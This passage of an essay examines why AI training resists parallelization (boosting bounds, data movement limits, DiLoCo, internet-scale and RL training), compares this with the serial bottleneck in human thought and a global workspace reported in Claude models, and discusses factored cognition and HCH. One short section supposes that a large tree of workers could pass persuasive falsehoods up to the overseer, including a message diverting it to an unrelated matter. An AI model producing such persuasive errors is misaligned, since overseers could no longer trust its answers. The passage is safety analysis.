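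Karbasi and Larsen (2023), in *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, proved that using fewer than about (1/γ) ln m rounds (280 in this example) requires exponentially more calls to the weak learner. They also gave a method that makes all its calls in a single round by training on an enormous list of possible weightings at once. It must still combine the classifiers through about as many sequential steps as AdaBoost has rounds. Long and Servedio had earlier proved a stronger limit for a narrower class of boosters.

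That left open how much one could save between 280 and 5,500 rounds. *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* (2024) tightened the lower bound, and *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2024) gave an algorithm that matches it across the whole range, up to logarithmic factors. A booster can use fewer rounds than AdaBoost, but the parallel work rises exponentially as the number of rounds falls.

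The other result concerns convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl and have no separate valleys to get stuck in. An algorithm looks for the bottom by computing the height and slope at points it chooses. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) notes that parallel processors greatly help compute the slope at one point. Using them to evaluate many points at once helps much less.

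*Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) studies convex functions of n variables that may have sharp creases. In the worst case, an algorithm that evaluates polynomially many points per round does no better than one that evaluates a single point per round for roughly the first n^(1/3) rounds, or about 100 rounds for a million variables. Balkanski and Singer acknowledge that their proof is close to one Nemirovski published in 1994. Bubeck and colleagues later extended the limit to about √n rounds, or 1,000 for a million variables, and showed that parallel evaluations can help after that.

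Both theorems depend on limiting what the algorithm can know. A booster must work with every possible weak learner, which it can call but not inspect. With the hard convex functions, querying distant points reveals almost nothing about which direction leads downhill. People who train a neural network can inspect and redesign all of it, and they have no reason to choose one whose loss is as hard as possible to minimize.

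The loss of a neural network isn't convex either. This makes the worst case harder, since convex functions are only a small part of all functions, but we can infer little from this about the networks people actually train. The theorems make it plausible that learning needs many rounds, but the evidence that neural networks do need them comes from experiments like those on batch size.

### When moving data takes longer than computing

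If the batch can't grow, engineers can still spread each update over more chips, but the chips then spend a growing share of their time moving data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph picture multiplying two matrices as a block, whose volume is the arithmetic and whose faces are the numbers a chip has to load or send. With eight times as many GPUs, each gets a block with sides half as long. Each GPU then does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, which is twice as much data per calculation as before.

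Latency also sets a minimum time for each step. If the run in the earlier example lasts three months, each of its 45 million layer computations can take 0.17 seconds, which is plenty. In the same three months, a hypothetical run with a billion updates through 100 layers would have only 39 microseconds for each layer computation. If the time per layer is shorter than a GPU needs to start a calculation and pass on the result, no number of GPUs can finish the run in time.

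Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated where these limits lie for a three-month run, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

- With the usual technology of 2024, GPUs become noticeably less efficient above about 10²⁸ FLOP.
- Specialized high-bandwidth connections raise this to about 10³⁰, where delays start to dominate.
- At about 10³¹ FLOP, delays make the run impossible even at low efficiency.

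Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the same work, puts the limit of efficient training at 2 × 10²⁸ floating-point operations. According to the paper, better connections could raise that limit at most 100-fold, and going further would require larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers.

Frontier training is getting closer to the lowest of these limits. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a gigawatt-scale site could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Meta has since completed the first phase of a site on that scale, Prometheus in Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings working as a single machine, and a plan for about a million. Each rack connects 72 GPUs so closely that they act as one accelerator. The estimate of 10²⁸ assumed older chips, so efficiency probably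 now begins to fall at a larger scale.

Large machines also break down more often. When all GPUs work in step, a fault in one can stop the rest. Lee and colleagues report one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours when training Meta's Muse Wonder models, which they later improved to one per 54,000. At the earlier rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes. Even at the improved rate, a job on a million GPUs would stop about every three minutes. Meta still spent more than 85% of the time in the main phase of training on useful work, a share known as goodput.

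### Training with rare exchanges

Engineers can also let the copies of a model differ for a while during training. Google DeepMind researchers published one such method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in 2023. Suppose eight data centers each train a copy of the model on their own share of the text for 100 updates, without contacting the others. Each data center then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The system averages the eight differences, treats the average as a gradient, and uses it to take one large step from the old parameters. Every data center continues training from the updated parameters.

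Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 local updates per exchange, which cut the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. DiLoCo reduces how often the sites have to wait for each other, but it does not shorten the chain of updates, since each site still makes its own one after another.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them only approximates ordinary training. How much this hurts training depends on the comparison. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters and found that DiLoCo reached a lower loss than data parallelism, with less than a hundredth of the communication. But Epoch AI calculates from the same study that going from one copy to eight hurts training as much as losing a third of the computation. If every further eightfold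 increase had the same effect, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as one central run, though nobody has tested the method with nearly that many copies.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer version of DiLoCo in which the sites don't wait for each other when they exchange parameters. The sites send the parameters in 24 fragments, one at a time, in the background. A central program combines the fragments from the sites that have reported and leaves out any sites that are broken or late.

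*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) simulated the failures of 1.2 million chips, each of which breaks once a year on average, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight independent groups of chips, goodput was 88%. A 5-billion-parameter model scored an average of 69.8 on text benchmarks under these conditions, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. The paper contrasts the 88% goodput with 27% for data parallelism that stops whenever a chip fails. A better baseline, which carries on with the remaining chips, reached 58%.

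In another experiment in the paper, eight groups of chips from two generations trained a small model at different speeds. When all the groups waited for the slowest, goodput was 84%, and the model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks and 37.6 on image benchmarks. When the central program accepted updates as soon as any group sent one, goodput rose to 100%, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding a short grace period, which let more groups join each exchange, kept goodput at 100% and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0.

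These methods let a company train one model across distant sites. Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization, though the model is small by frontier standards. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centers first. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes new networks from Google, Cisco and Marvell for clusters that outgrow one building.

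Distance alone would not prevent such runs, since 235,000 round trips through 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber take only about 40 minutes. The volume of data is the harder problem. Epoch AI estimates that sending DeepSeek v3's gradients over a typical home connection would take about eight days per update, so training with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

### Training over the internet

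Several companies have nevertheless trained models on computers owned by many different people. The computation in this table is roughly six operations per parameter for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |

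Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo, with 100 local updates between exchanges. The computers trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Covenant-72B followed in 2026. *ImportAI 449* notes that Covenant-72B matches LLaMA 2, Meta's 2023 model.

Both projects copied the whole model to every participant, which limits who can take part. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* says each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight top-end GPUs, which cost about $50 per hour. Pluralis Research split its model into pipeline stages instead. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days, and that none of them ever held the full model. This run has been the easiest to join so far, but its model is much smaller than Covenant-72B.

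Claims of training larger models call for some caution. Macrocosmos announced distributed training at the 100-billion-parameter scale, but the company was describing its own product. 0G, another company in the field, concedes that the test of its method on a 107-billion-parameter model ran for only 4,000 steps, over a simulated connection.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so it did not narrow the gap in computation. The computation used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

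Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training will catch up with the largest centralized runs, mainly because of the hardware it would have to attract. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but companies that can afford so much hardware have little reason to spread it across many sites. Many proposals for regulating AI depend on this gap remaining.

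### Why reinforcement learning divides differently

After a model has learned from text, companies usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes more GPU time than updating the model, and the attempts don't depend on each other, so thousands of machines can generate them at once.

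Sending attempts also takes less bandwidth than sending gradients. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is tens of kilobytes, while the gradient of a model with 32 billion parameters is 64 gigabytes. The machines that write attempts need to send only text and don't need to contact each other. Pluralis Research's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a star-shaped network in which a central cluster sends out new parameters and home computers send back attempts.

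The new parameters still take time to arrive. A 64-gigabyte download takes 17 minutes at 500 megabits per second, and by then the central cluster may have updated the model again. Developers therefore let machines work with a slightly outdated model, often two to five updates old. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way on more than 800 machines in 2025. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much computation as those that updated the model.

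Reinforcement learning may also make better use of large batches. McCandlish and colleagues expected complex reinforcement learning tasks to have a larger noise scale, because the environment is partly random and it is hard to tell which action led to success. Their Dota 2 agent used batches of more than a million time steps.

Each attempt is still sequential, however, because the model writes one token after another. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 minutes, no matter how many other machines are working. Developers can run shorter attempts in the meantime, but if success depends on long ones, the model can't learn from those until they finish.

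## How does the brain combine parallel parts with serial thought?

The human brain seems to do most of its work in parallel but to pass some decisions through a stage that handles only one at a time. It has about 10¹¹ neurons, which can all be active at the same time, and no single neuron directs the rest. Such a stage would explain why people struggle to do even two simple tasks at once.

### A hundred steps in half a second

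A neuron takes roughly five milliseconds to collect signals from other neurons and send one of its own. A person can recognize a face or understand a word in about half a second, which leaves time for only about 100 neural steps in sequence. Feldman and Ballard (1982) made this argument when most cognitive scientists still modeled the mind on serial computers. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* calls it the hundred-step rule and notes that the best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks.

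Many neurons therefore have to work at the same time. If 1% of the brain's neurons each complete one step every five milliseconds, together they complete 10¹¹ steps in half a second. A single unit as slow as a neuron would take about 16 years to complete that many.

The rule applies only to quick judgments. A chess player who thinks about a move for an hour has time for 720,000 neural steps in a row. Similarly, a single pass through a transformer is shallow, but a written chain of thought adds depth.

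### Two tasks at once

When people have to respond to two things in quick succession, they respond to the second one late. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. It can reach hundreds of milliseconds, even when one task uses the ears and the other the eyes.

In *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, Sigman and Dehaene (2005) asked people to judge whether a tone was high or low and whether a number on a screen was larger or smaller than 45. They varied the order of the tasks and the time between them. In their model, each task has three stages: perceiving the stimulus, deciding on a response and making the movement. Perception and movement can overlap with any stage of the other task, but only one decision can be made at a time.

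Suppose perception takes 150 milliseconds, the decision 200 and the movement 150, so either task alone takes 500. If both stimuli appear together, the second decision can't start until the first one ends, at 350 milliseconds, and the second response comes 200 milliseconds late. If the second stimulus appears 100 milliseconds after the first, its response is 100 milliseconds late. With a gap of 200 milliseconds or more, there is no delay.

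Sigman and Dehaene tested the model by making different stages of the number task harder. Asking people to tap twice instead of once added 249 milliseconds to their responses when they did the number task alone. But when the tone task followed, the extra tap did not delay the response to the tone, because the decision about the number was already over. Using numbers close to 45, which are harder to compare, added only 41 milliseconds, but this also delayed the response to the tone when the tone came soon after the number. The results showed that the comparison is in the bottleneck, while reading the number and tapping can overlap with the other task.

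### Can practice remove the bottleneck?

Schumacher and colleagues (2001) gave people two easy tasks, pressing a key in response to a visual signal and speaking in response to a tone, and told them to treat both as equally important. After several practice sessions, some participants did both together almost as fast as either one alone. This is hard to explain if the brain can never make two decisions at once.

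A bottleneck could still exist without causing a visible delay. If practice shortens each decision from 200 milliseconds to 50, one decision has to wait for the other only when both stimuli are ready within 50 milliseconds of each other, and then for at most 50 milliseconds. The experiment shows that practice can nearly eliminate the delay for some simple tasks, but not how it does so.

Tombu and Jolicoeur (2003) proposed that two decisions can run at the same time but share a limited capacity. Suppose each needs 200 milliseconds of full capacity. If they take turns, one finishes after 200 milliseconds and the other after 400. If they share capacity equally, both finish after 400. Sharing is more flexible, but it isn't equivalent to having two processors because it doesn't finish the pair any sooner.

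If two tasks share capacity, the response to the first should also slow. According to *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, the gap between the stimuli usually has little effect on that response, so the first task seems to get most of the capacity. People may partly choose to give it priority. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes theories in which people handle the decisions one after the other as a strategy, not because the brain forces them to. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a delay than for a fixed structure that causes it.

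### Why a bottleneck might be useful

*Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that hundreds of studies have attributed the delay to the stage where people select a response, but none has explained why that stage overloads so easily. One plausible reason is that a person has only one body. Different brain areas can process the options of turning left and turning right at the same time, but something has to prevent the person from attempting both at once.

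Working memory, the small amount of information that people hold in mind while using it, has a similar limit. People can usually compare two displays of three or four colored squares accurately, but they make many more mistakes when there are more squares. Frankland, Webb and Cohen argue in *No Coincidence, George* that this limit is a drawback of reusing what one has learned.

Someone who has learned ten colors and 100 places can represent 1,000 combinations with 110 reusable codes. She can understand "a green square in the top left corner" even if she has never seen one. But to remember a particular display, she has to temporarily link each color to its place. If the brain stores all these links in the same set of connections, the links interfere with each other, and when there are too many, she starts to recall mixtures of them.

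Frankland and colleagues model this with a Hopfield network, which stores a pattern by strengthening the connections between units that are active together, and can then complete the pattern from a part of it. A network of N on-off units can represent 2ᴺ different states, but it can reliably store only about N/(2 log₂ N) patterns at a time:

| Units | States it can represent | Patterns it can store at once |
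|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 billion | 3 |
| 256 | 10⁷⁷ | 16 |
| 512 | 10¹⁵⁴ | 28 |

A modest network can therefore represent almost anything, but only a few things at a time. With realistic codes for color and place, the model's accuracy drops when the number of items rises from three to four, as it does in people. The model also reproduces the finding that people can reliably identify only about six tones by pitch.

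The preprint fits the model to older experiments on memory and perception, so it is not direct evidence about multitasking. The exact limit also depends on the learning rule, and Frankland and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have worked to increase the capacity of such networks. Still, the same reasoning plausibly applies to doing two tasks at once. If both tasks use the same code for numbers, a person doing them together risks mixing up the numbers. Separate codes would avoid this, but the person would then have to learn about numbers twice. Practice may reduce the delay between two tasks partly by building separate codes for them.

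### One choice at a time in Soar and ACT-R

Researchers have also built software that combines parallel parts with serial choice. Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, programs meant to provide the basic machinery of a mind. In Soar, many rules can propose actions at the same time, but the program selects one action, called an operator, and carries it out. At a junction in a maze, for example, the rules might propose every branch, and Soar picks one. If its knowledge doesn't settle the choice, Soar treats the choice as a new problem to solve. ACT-R has separate modules for vision, memory and movement that run in parallel, but only one rule at a time can act on their results.

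A cycle in either program represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought. Half a second allows about ten choices in a row, each with time for about ten neural steps. The designers chose these figures partly to match human reaction times, so the programs' success at imitating people doesn't show that every intelligent system needs such a bottleneck. But a bottleneck is compatible with the effects of practice. Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne (2005) reproduced nearly perfect performance on two tasks at once in ACT-R, where practice made the central steps so short that they rarely collided.

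scijones, in *thinking about parallel computing for thinking*, a blog post by someone who works on Soar, suggests that the bottleneck may come from the need for consistent knowledge. Distributed databases face a similar problem. If every copy of the data has to agree before it answers a query, the user waits. If each copy answers immediately, the copies can contradict each other, and the system has to repair the conflicts later. A swarm of agents could likewise split up and act quickly, but to pursue a common plan it would eventually have to agree on what had happened. The post is openly speculative, but the trade-off in databases is real.

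### The global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes how a serial stage could help the brain's parallel parts work together. Specialized circuits for functions such as vision, language and movement do most of their work separately and unconsciously. Pieces of information compete to enter a shared workspace, which broadcasts them one at a time to all the circuits. According to the theory, being conscious of something means that it is being broadcast in this way.

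A shared channel also saves wiring. If 1,000 specialists each had a direct line to every other, they would need 999,000 one-way lines. With a common workspace, 2,000 are enough, one in and one out for each specialist. But if every specialist has to receive the same message, only one message can go out at a time.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, summarize the evidence from the brain. When people become aware of a stimulus, brain activity rises suddenly after about 250 milliseconds and spreads to many areas. Neuroscientists call this ignition. An unnoticed stimulus causes only a brief, local response. At the threshold of awareness, the same image sometimes triggers ignition and sometimes doesn't. These findings fit global workspace theory, but neuroscientists still disagree about whether it explains consciousness.

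### A similar structure in a language model

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported a structure with some of the same properties inside the company's Claude models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how small changes to a model's internal state affect its chance of producing each word, now or later in the text, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. This gave them one direction in the internal state for each word, which they could use to read or change what the model was ready to say. They call the states that combine a few of these directions the J-space.

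The model also uses the J-space for reasoning that it does not write down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-space contained "spider", although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such replacements gave the expected new answer in 70% of 50 similar questions.

Routine processing depended on the J-space much less. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

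In another test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position in the text, across many layers. The model could still classify sentences and recall simple facts, but it failed almost completely at questions that required an unspoken intermediate step. The removal hurt its performance on math problems less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

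The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal state. About 25 word directions were active at a time, but many had related meanings. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

This likeness to the human workspace has several limits:

- Gurnee and colleagues did not find separate specialist modules competing for access, and information passes through the layers once, without the feedback loops that sustain the workspace in the brain.
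- The model has a J-space at every position in the text. When it reads 10,000 tokens at once, it fills 10,000 of these small workspaces in parallel, and later positions can look up what earlier ones computed. A person has nothing comparable.
- It could hold two concepts in mind at once. It did have trouble with arithmetic in several steps while holding another concept, but Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss as moderate.

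Ambiguous inputs did produce something like ignition. The researchers blended the internal codes for two countries in varying proportions. The early layers reflected the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the network, the internal state switched sharply to one country or the other.

The paper suggests that learning systems converge on a workspace when they need to reason flexibly, though it takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache find this convergence plausible, but they helped develop the theory and discussed drafts with Anthropic's team. Language models also learn from human-written text, so they are not an independent test of whether every intelligent system would develop a workspace.

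### Dense connections

The brain shows that slow parts can produce intelligent behavior if enough of them work in parallel, but it doesn't show that they could do so independently. A typical neuron connects to thousands of others, and each message carries at most a few bits, so neurons have to communicate constantly. A judgment that takes 100 neural steps can involve 100 rounds of messages in half a second. If people carried out the same steps and each round took ten seconds, the judgment would take about 17 minutes.

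A team of people or AI agents communicates in the opposite way. Each member can think at length alone, then sends a long message that the others need time to read. We can therefore infer little from the brain's success about how well such a team would do. We can infer equally little from the brain's bottleneck about the limits of machines, because the bottleneck may come from having one body or from the way human memory stores links, and an engineer could change both in a machine.

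## Can a hard question be solved in small, separate pieces?

Neurons work together by constantly exchanging messages, but the members of a group of people or AI agents could each answer one small question while knowing almost nothing about the rest. The research organization Ought calls this factored cognition, and its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. If it concerns a field of physics you have never heard of, you will probably fail. Now suppose you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who are as able and motivated as you and also have 15 minutes each, but run so fast that you see their answers immediately. You could then answer many more questions, and more still if each copy had 100 copies of its own.

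Groups can divide some intellectual work, but people dispute whether they can split nearly all of it into pieces that someone can solve without knowing what the whole task is for. Companies rarely divide work this way, because people on a team usually know what the project is.

### A question passes through a tree

Suppose a town wants to know whether it would save money over ten years by replacing its 4,000 streetlights with LED lamps. The person at the top of the tree asks three workers what the new lamps would cost, how much electricity they would save per year, and what the town pays for electricity. The second question is too big for the worker who receives it, so she asks three others how much power each old lamp draws, how much each new one would draw, and how many hours per year the lamps are on. They answer 150 watts, 60 watts and 4,000 hours, and she reports a saving of 1.44 million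 kilowatt-hours per year. The other two workers report $1.6 million for the lamps and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over ten years, the town would therefore save $2.16 million on electricity, which is $560,000 more than the lamps would cost.

None of the workers at the bottom had to know about the budget. But the tree can also produce a wrong answer when every worker answers correctly. Suppose the town already dims its old lamps to half power for half the night. The worker who looked up their power was asked only for the wattage, and correctly answered 150. If the new lamps would burn at full power all night, the actual saving is 840,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth $1.26 million over ten years, so the town would lose $340,000.

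Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an idealized version of such a tree called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. If Hugh always passes the question on unchanged, no copy ever works on it. The machine helps him only if he asks it smaller questions than the one he received, and answers a question himself once it is small enough.

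Such trees get large quickly. If each worker asks b questions and the tree has L levels, it contains

1 + b + b² + … + b^(L−1) = (b^L − 1)/(b − 1) workers

| Questions per worker | Levels | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 100 | 4 | 1,010,101 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.1 billion |
| 2 | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The million workers in the second row spend 15 minutes each, or about 250,000 hours in total. If every worker sends out all her questions at once, the longest chain is four workers long, and the answer is ready within an hour. But a worker often needs one answer before she knows what to ask next. If all of them ask one question at a time and wait for the answer, only one person works at a time, and the tree takes 29 years.

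Nobody could hire 10³⁰ people, so Christiano's plan, iterated distillation and amplification, replaces them with an AI model. The model first learns to imitate a person who answers small questions. The person then answers harder questions with the model's help, and a new model learns to imitate the pair. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree. If the imitation were perfect, 99 rounds would be enough for the 100-level tree.

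### Why small pieces appealed to safety researchers

Training by imitation requires examples, and recording thousands of people thinking for ten minutes is much easier than recording even a few thinking for ten years. Ought argues that the only concrete way to turn deliberation into training data is to break it into many small tasks and record what people do in each.

Small tasks are also easier to supervise. Ought contrasts systems that people train by judging final results with systems in which people supervise each step of the reasoning. An overseer who receives only a finished plan for a power grid may be unable to judge whether it will work. If a tree of questions produced the plan, she can open any question, read the answers to its sub-questions in plain language, and check whether the conclusion follows, even if no one person could have written the plan.

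All this is useful only if the tree is about as capable as systems built in other ways. If dividing the work makes the system much less capable, companies will have a strong incentive to train systems on final results instead. Ought therefore set out to measure how much people could do when a task was split into small pieces.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes Ought's best-known trial, in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and working code. One of the easier puzzles is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes with the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. A second player who had not seen the earlier work then took over the notes and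 code for ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer.

Between September and November 2018, the players started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. At that rate, a single programmer would solve all 40 in 13 to 60 hours, a range that includes the relay's 48 hours.

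That comparison is unfair to the relay because the players were spread thinly across the problems. They averaged about seven turns per problem, and only 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five people. Many attempts stopped early. Goldhaber and Evans say the results do not show that relay work is much less efficient than ordinary work, since players might learn better strategies with practice. They conclude only that it is probably less efficient for inexperienced players on problems of this kind.

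The failures are more informative than the success rate. The longest chain had 41 players and still ended with a one-line bug that wrongly marked the first digit of a number as unused. Nobody could both understand the program and find the mistake in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by 0.00000001, and the problem still counted as unsolved.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but no clear next step. Sometimes reading the document took the whole ten-minute turn. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a task that made sense by itself. For a problem about primes, for example, an earlier player asked for a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. According to a secondhand account from a participant, players often failed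 to build on each other's progress until one of them ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn.

The relay also differed from HCH because its players worked in a chain, not a tree, and could see the whole problem. These differences limit what we can learn from its failures. Ought (2018) explains that the relay software was meant to explore which strategies people develop when they don't have to ask and answer separate questions. The organization built other software, Mosaic, for trees in which each person sees only one subquestion.

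In 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the work of answering a question to splitting up the work of evaluating an expert's answer. More than 60 participants worked a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments. In one experiment, participants judged arguments for claims about movie reviews, one step at a time. They could identify some false claims by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid, even in arguments of one to five steps. So checking in small pieces was difficult too, at least for these participants and guidelines.

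### Can the pieces do without context?

The relay players had trouble partly because understanding a problem takes time, and each new player had to start again. Some understanding may take weeks. A mathematician who has worked on a problem for a month has a sense of which approaches are promising, and she may not be able to write it down for a successor. People also replace their concepts as they learn, so a question that once took a page to state takes only a word. A worker who starts fresh every 15 minutes can benefit from earlier learning only through notes.

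One optimistic guess about notes and delegation is that a tree with ten levels, and ten questions and one day per worker, could take someone from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. This is the billion-worker tree in the table, and it would use about three million years of labor. But one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, so no single worker could follow the final argument the way a physicist does.

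Engineers report a similar problem with dividing a design. Ten people developing a laser instrument constantly explain things to each other, because the best fix for a fault in the laser may be to change the algorithm, or to drop the affected feature if the customer turns out not to need it. To find such a fix, someone must know about the laser, the algorithm and the customer. If 100 engineers each spent a tenth of the time instead, it would be much less likely that any of them knew about all three. The streetlight question went wrong in the same way, because no worker knew both that the lamps were dimmed and why their wattage mattered.

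### What makes a good piece

One proposed way to tell a subproblem from further thinking about the whole problem is that a subproblem is a piece of work whose useful result is short. For example, a chess player who studies a position for an hour learns too much about too many moves to pass it all on in a brief message. But if she asks how good it is to move the bishop to e5 and finds that it loses in four turns, she can report that in a few words and forget the rest of her analysis of that move.

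On this view, a good way to divide a problem hides a lot of complexity. Three teams might each write 300,000 lines of a 900,000-line program. If the parts interact in only a few simple ways, each team needs to know only how the other two parts respond to its own. If the parts depend on each other in hundreds of ways, each team has to understand most of the program.

Some problems are hard to divide this way. The earlier question about two calendars has a one-bit answer, but finding it takes a great deal of communication. A piece with a short answer isn't necessarily a good one either, since "150 watts" left out the fact the town needed.

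Even where a good division exists, the workers in the HCH tree must find it. Suppose every true answer could be broken down into claims that a person can check in 15 minutes. A debater who already knew the answer could then defend it against any challenge, because the judge would only have to check the claim under dispute. The HCH workers have a harder job because they don't know the answer yet and must choose the pieces before they know which ones will matter. They could try every possible division, but the work of this brute-force search can grow exponentially.

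### Persuasive errors

A large tree may also select for false answers that sound right, even if nobody in it means to deceive anyone. Suppose its workers produce many false answers, and each has to convince three people in turn to reach the top. An answer that convinces half of its readers gets there one time in eight, while one that convinces 99% of them gets there 97% of the time. An error that reaches the top might be a message claiming that the person there urgently needs to know something unrelated to the original question.

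Workers who expect persuasive falsehoods can be more suspicious of what they read. Some errors would also fail an experiment, however appealing they sound, but a tree of workers that only passes text up and down can't run experiments. A larger tree can produce more falsehoods, which makes a very persuasive one more likely, so adding workers could make the problem worse unless some of them are good at catching errors.

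### Do copies escape the problems of firms?

Companies divide intellectual work every day, often badly, and critics of factored cognition take this as strong evidence against it. They say that most people in a bureaucracy are decent and trying to help, yet the bureaucracy still works badly. Supporters reply that firms suffer mainly from conflicting interests, as employees compete for credit and departments for bigger budgets. Nearly all economic theories of organizational inefficiency assume that the participants want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency disappears from the models, and it becomes puzzling why large firms exist. Copies of one person who all want to answer the same question have much less reason to fight each other.

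The critics answer that shared goals don't solve the problem of credit assignment, working out which contributions helped and which did harm. If the town loses money on its lamps even though every answer was correct, somebody has to discover that the fault lies in a question nobody asked. This is difficult even when everyone is honest. Startups of about 20 people often have little internal politics but still have plenty of trouble coordinating. Housemates who trust each other sometimes find it easier to set a price on a favor than to work out how much trouble it is for the other person.

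Supporters can accept this and still expect copies to do better. In a firm, people who want credit distort the record, which makes honest mistakes harder to trace. Copies would lack that motive, though they might still play down evidence against their own answers out of habit. Tracing mistakes also takes a lot of labor, which a tree of copies has in abundance. And copies need to develop a good procedure only once, whereas a firm has to train every employee in it.

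Neither side has measured how much of the trouble in firms comes from conflicting interests. The relay partly supports the critics, since its players were volunteers who all wanted to solve the problem but lacked time to understand each other's notes. But the players were also strangers with no practiced method, which would not be true of copies.

### Trees too large to test

Supporters of HCH can also argue that these trials were far too small. Before anyone had played, one of them predicted that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long by relay as it would take him alone. He would have been more hopeful if each person had 30 minutes. His hopes for HCH rest on trees with perhaps 10³⁰ workers, or at least a billion. He thinks that reasoning on that scale would look nothing like one person's reasoning, and that methods close to brute force, which are hopeless for 40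 people, might become practical.

This may be right, but it makes the idea hard to test. If a tree could work with 10³⁰ workers yet fail at every size anyone can try with people, failed trials are no evidence against it. Human organizations generally seem to get worse at coordinating as they grow, so we would need a specific reason to expect that trend to reverse. The plan also depends on each training round copying the previous group well. Imperfect copying might only require more rounds, as supporters expect, or the errors might build up.

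### A million moves without an error

AI models made larger trials practical. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that had to write out all the moves by themselves had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

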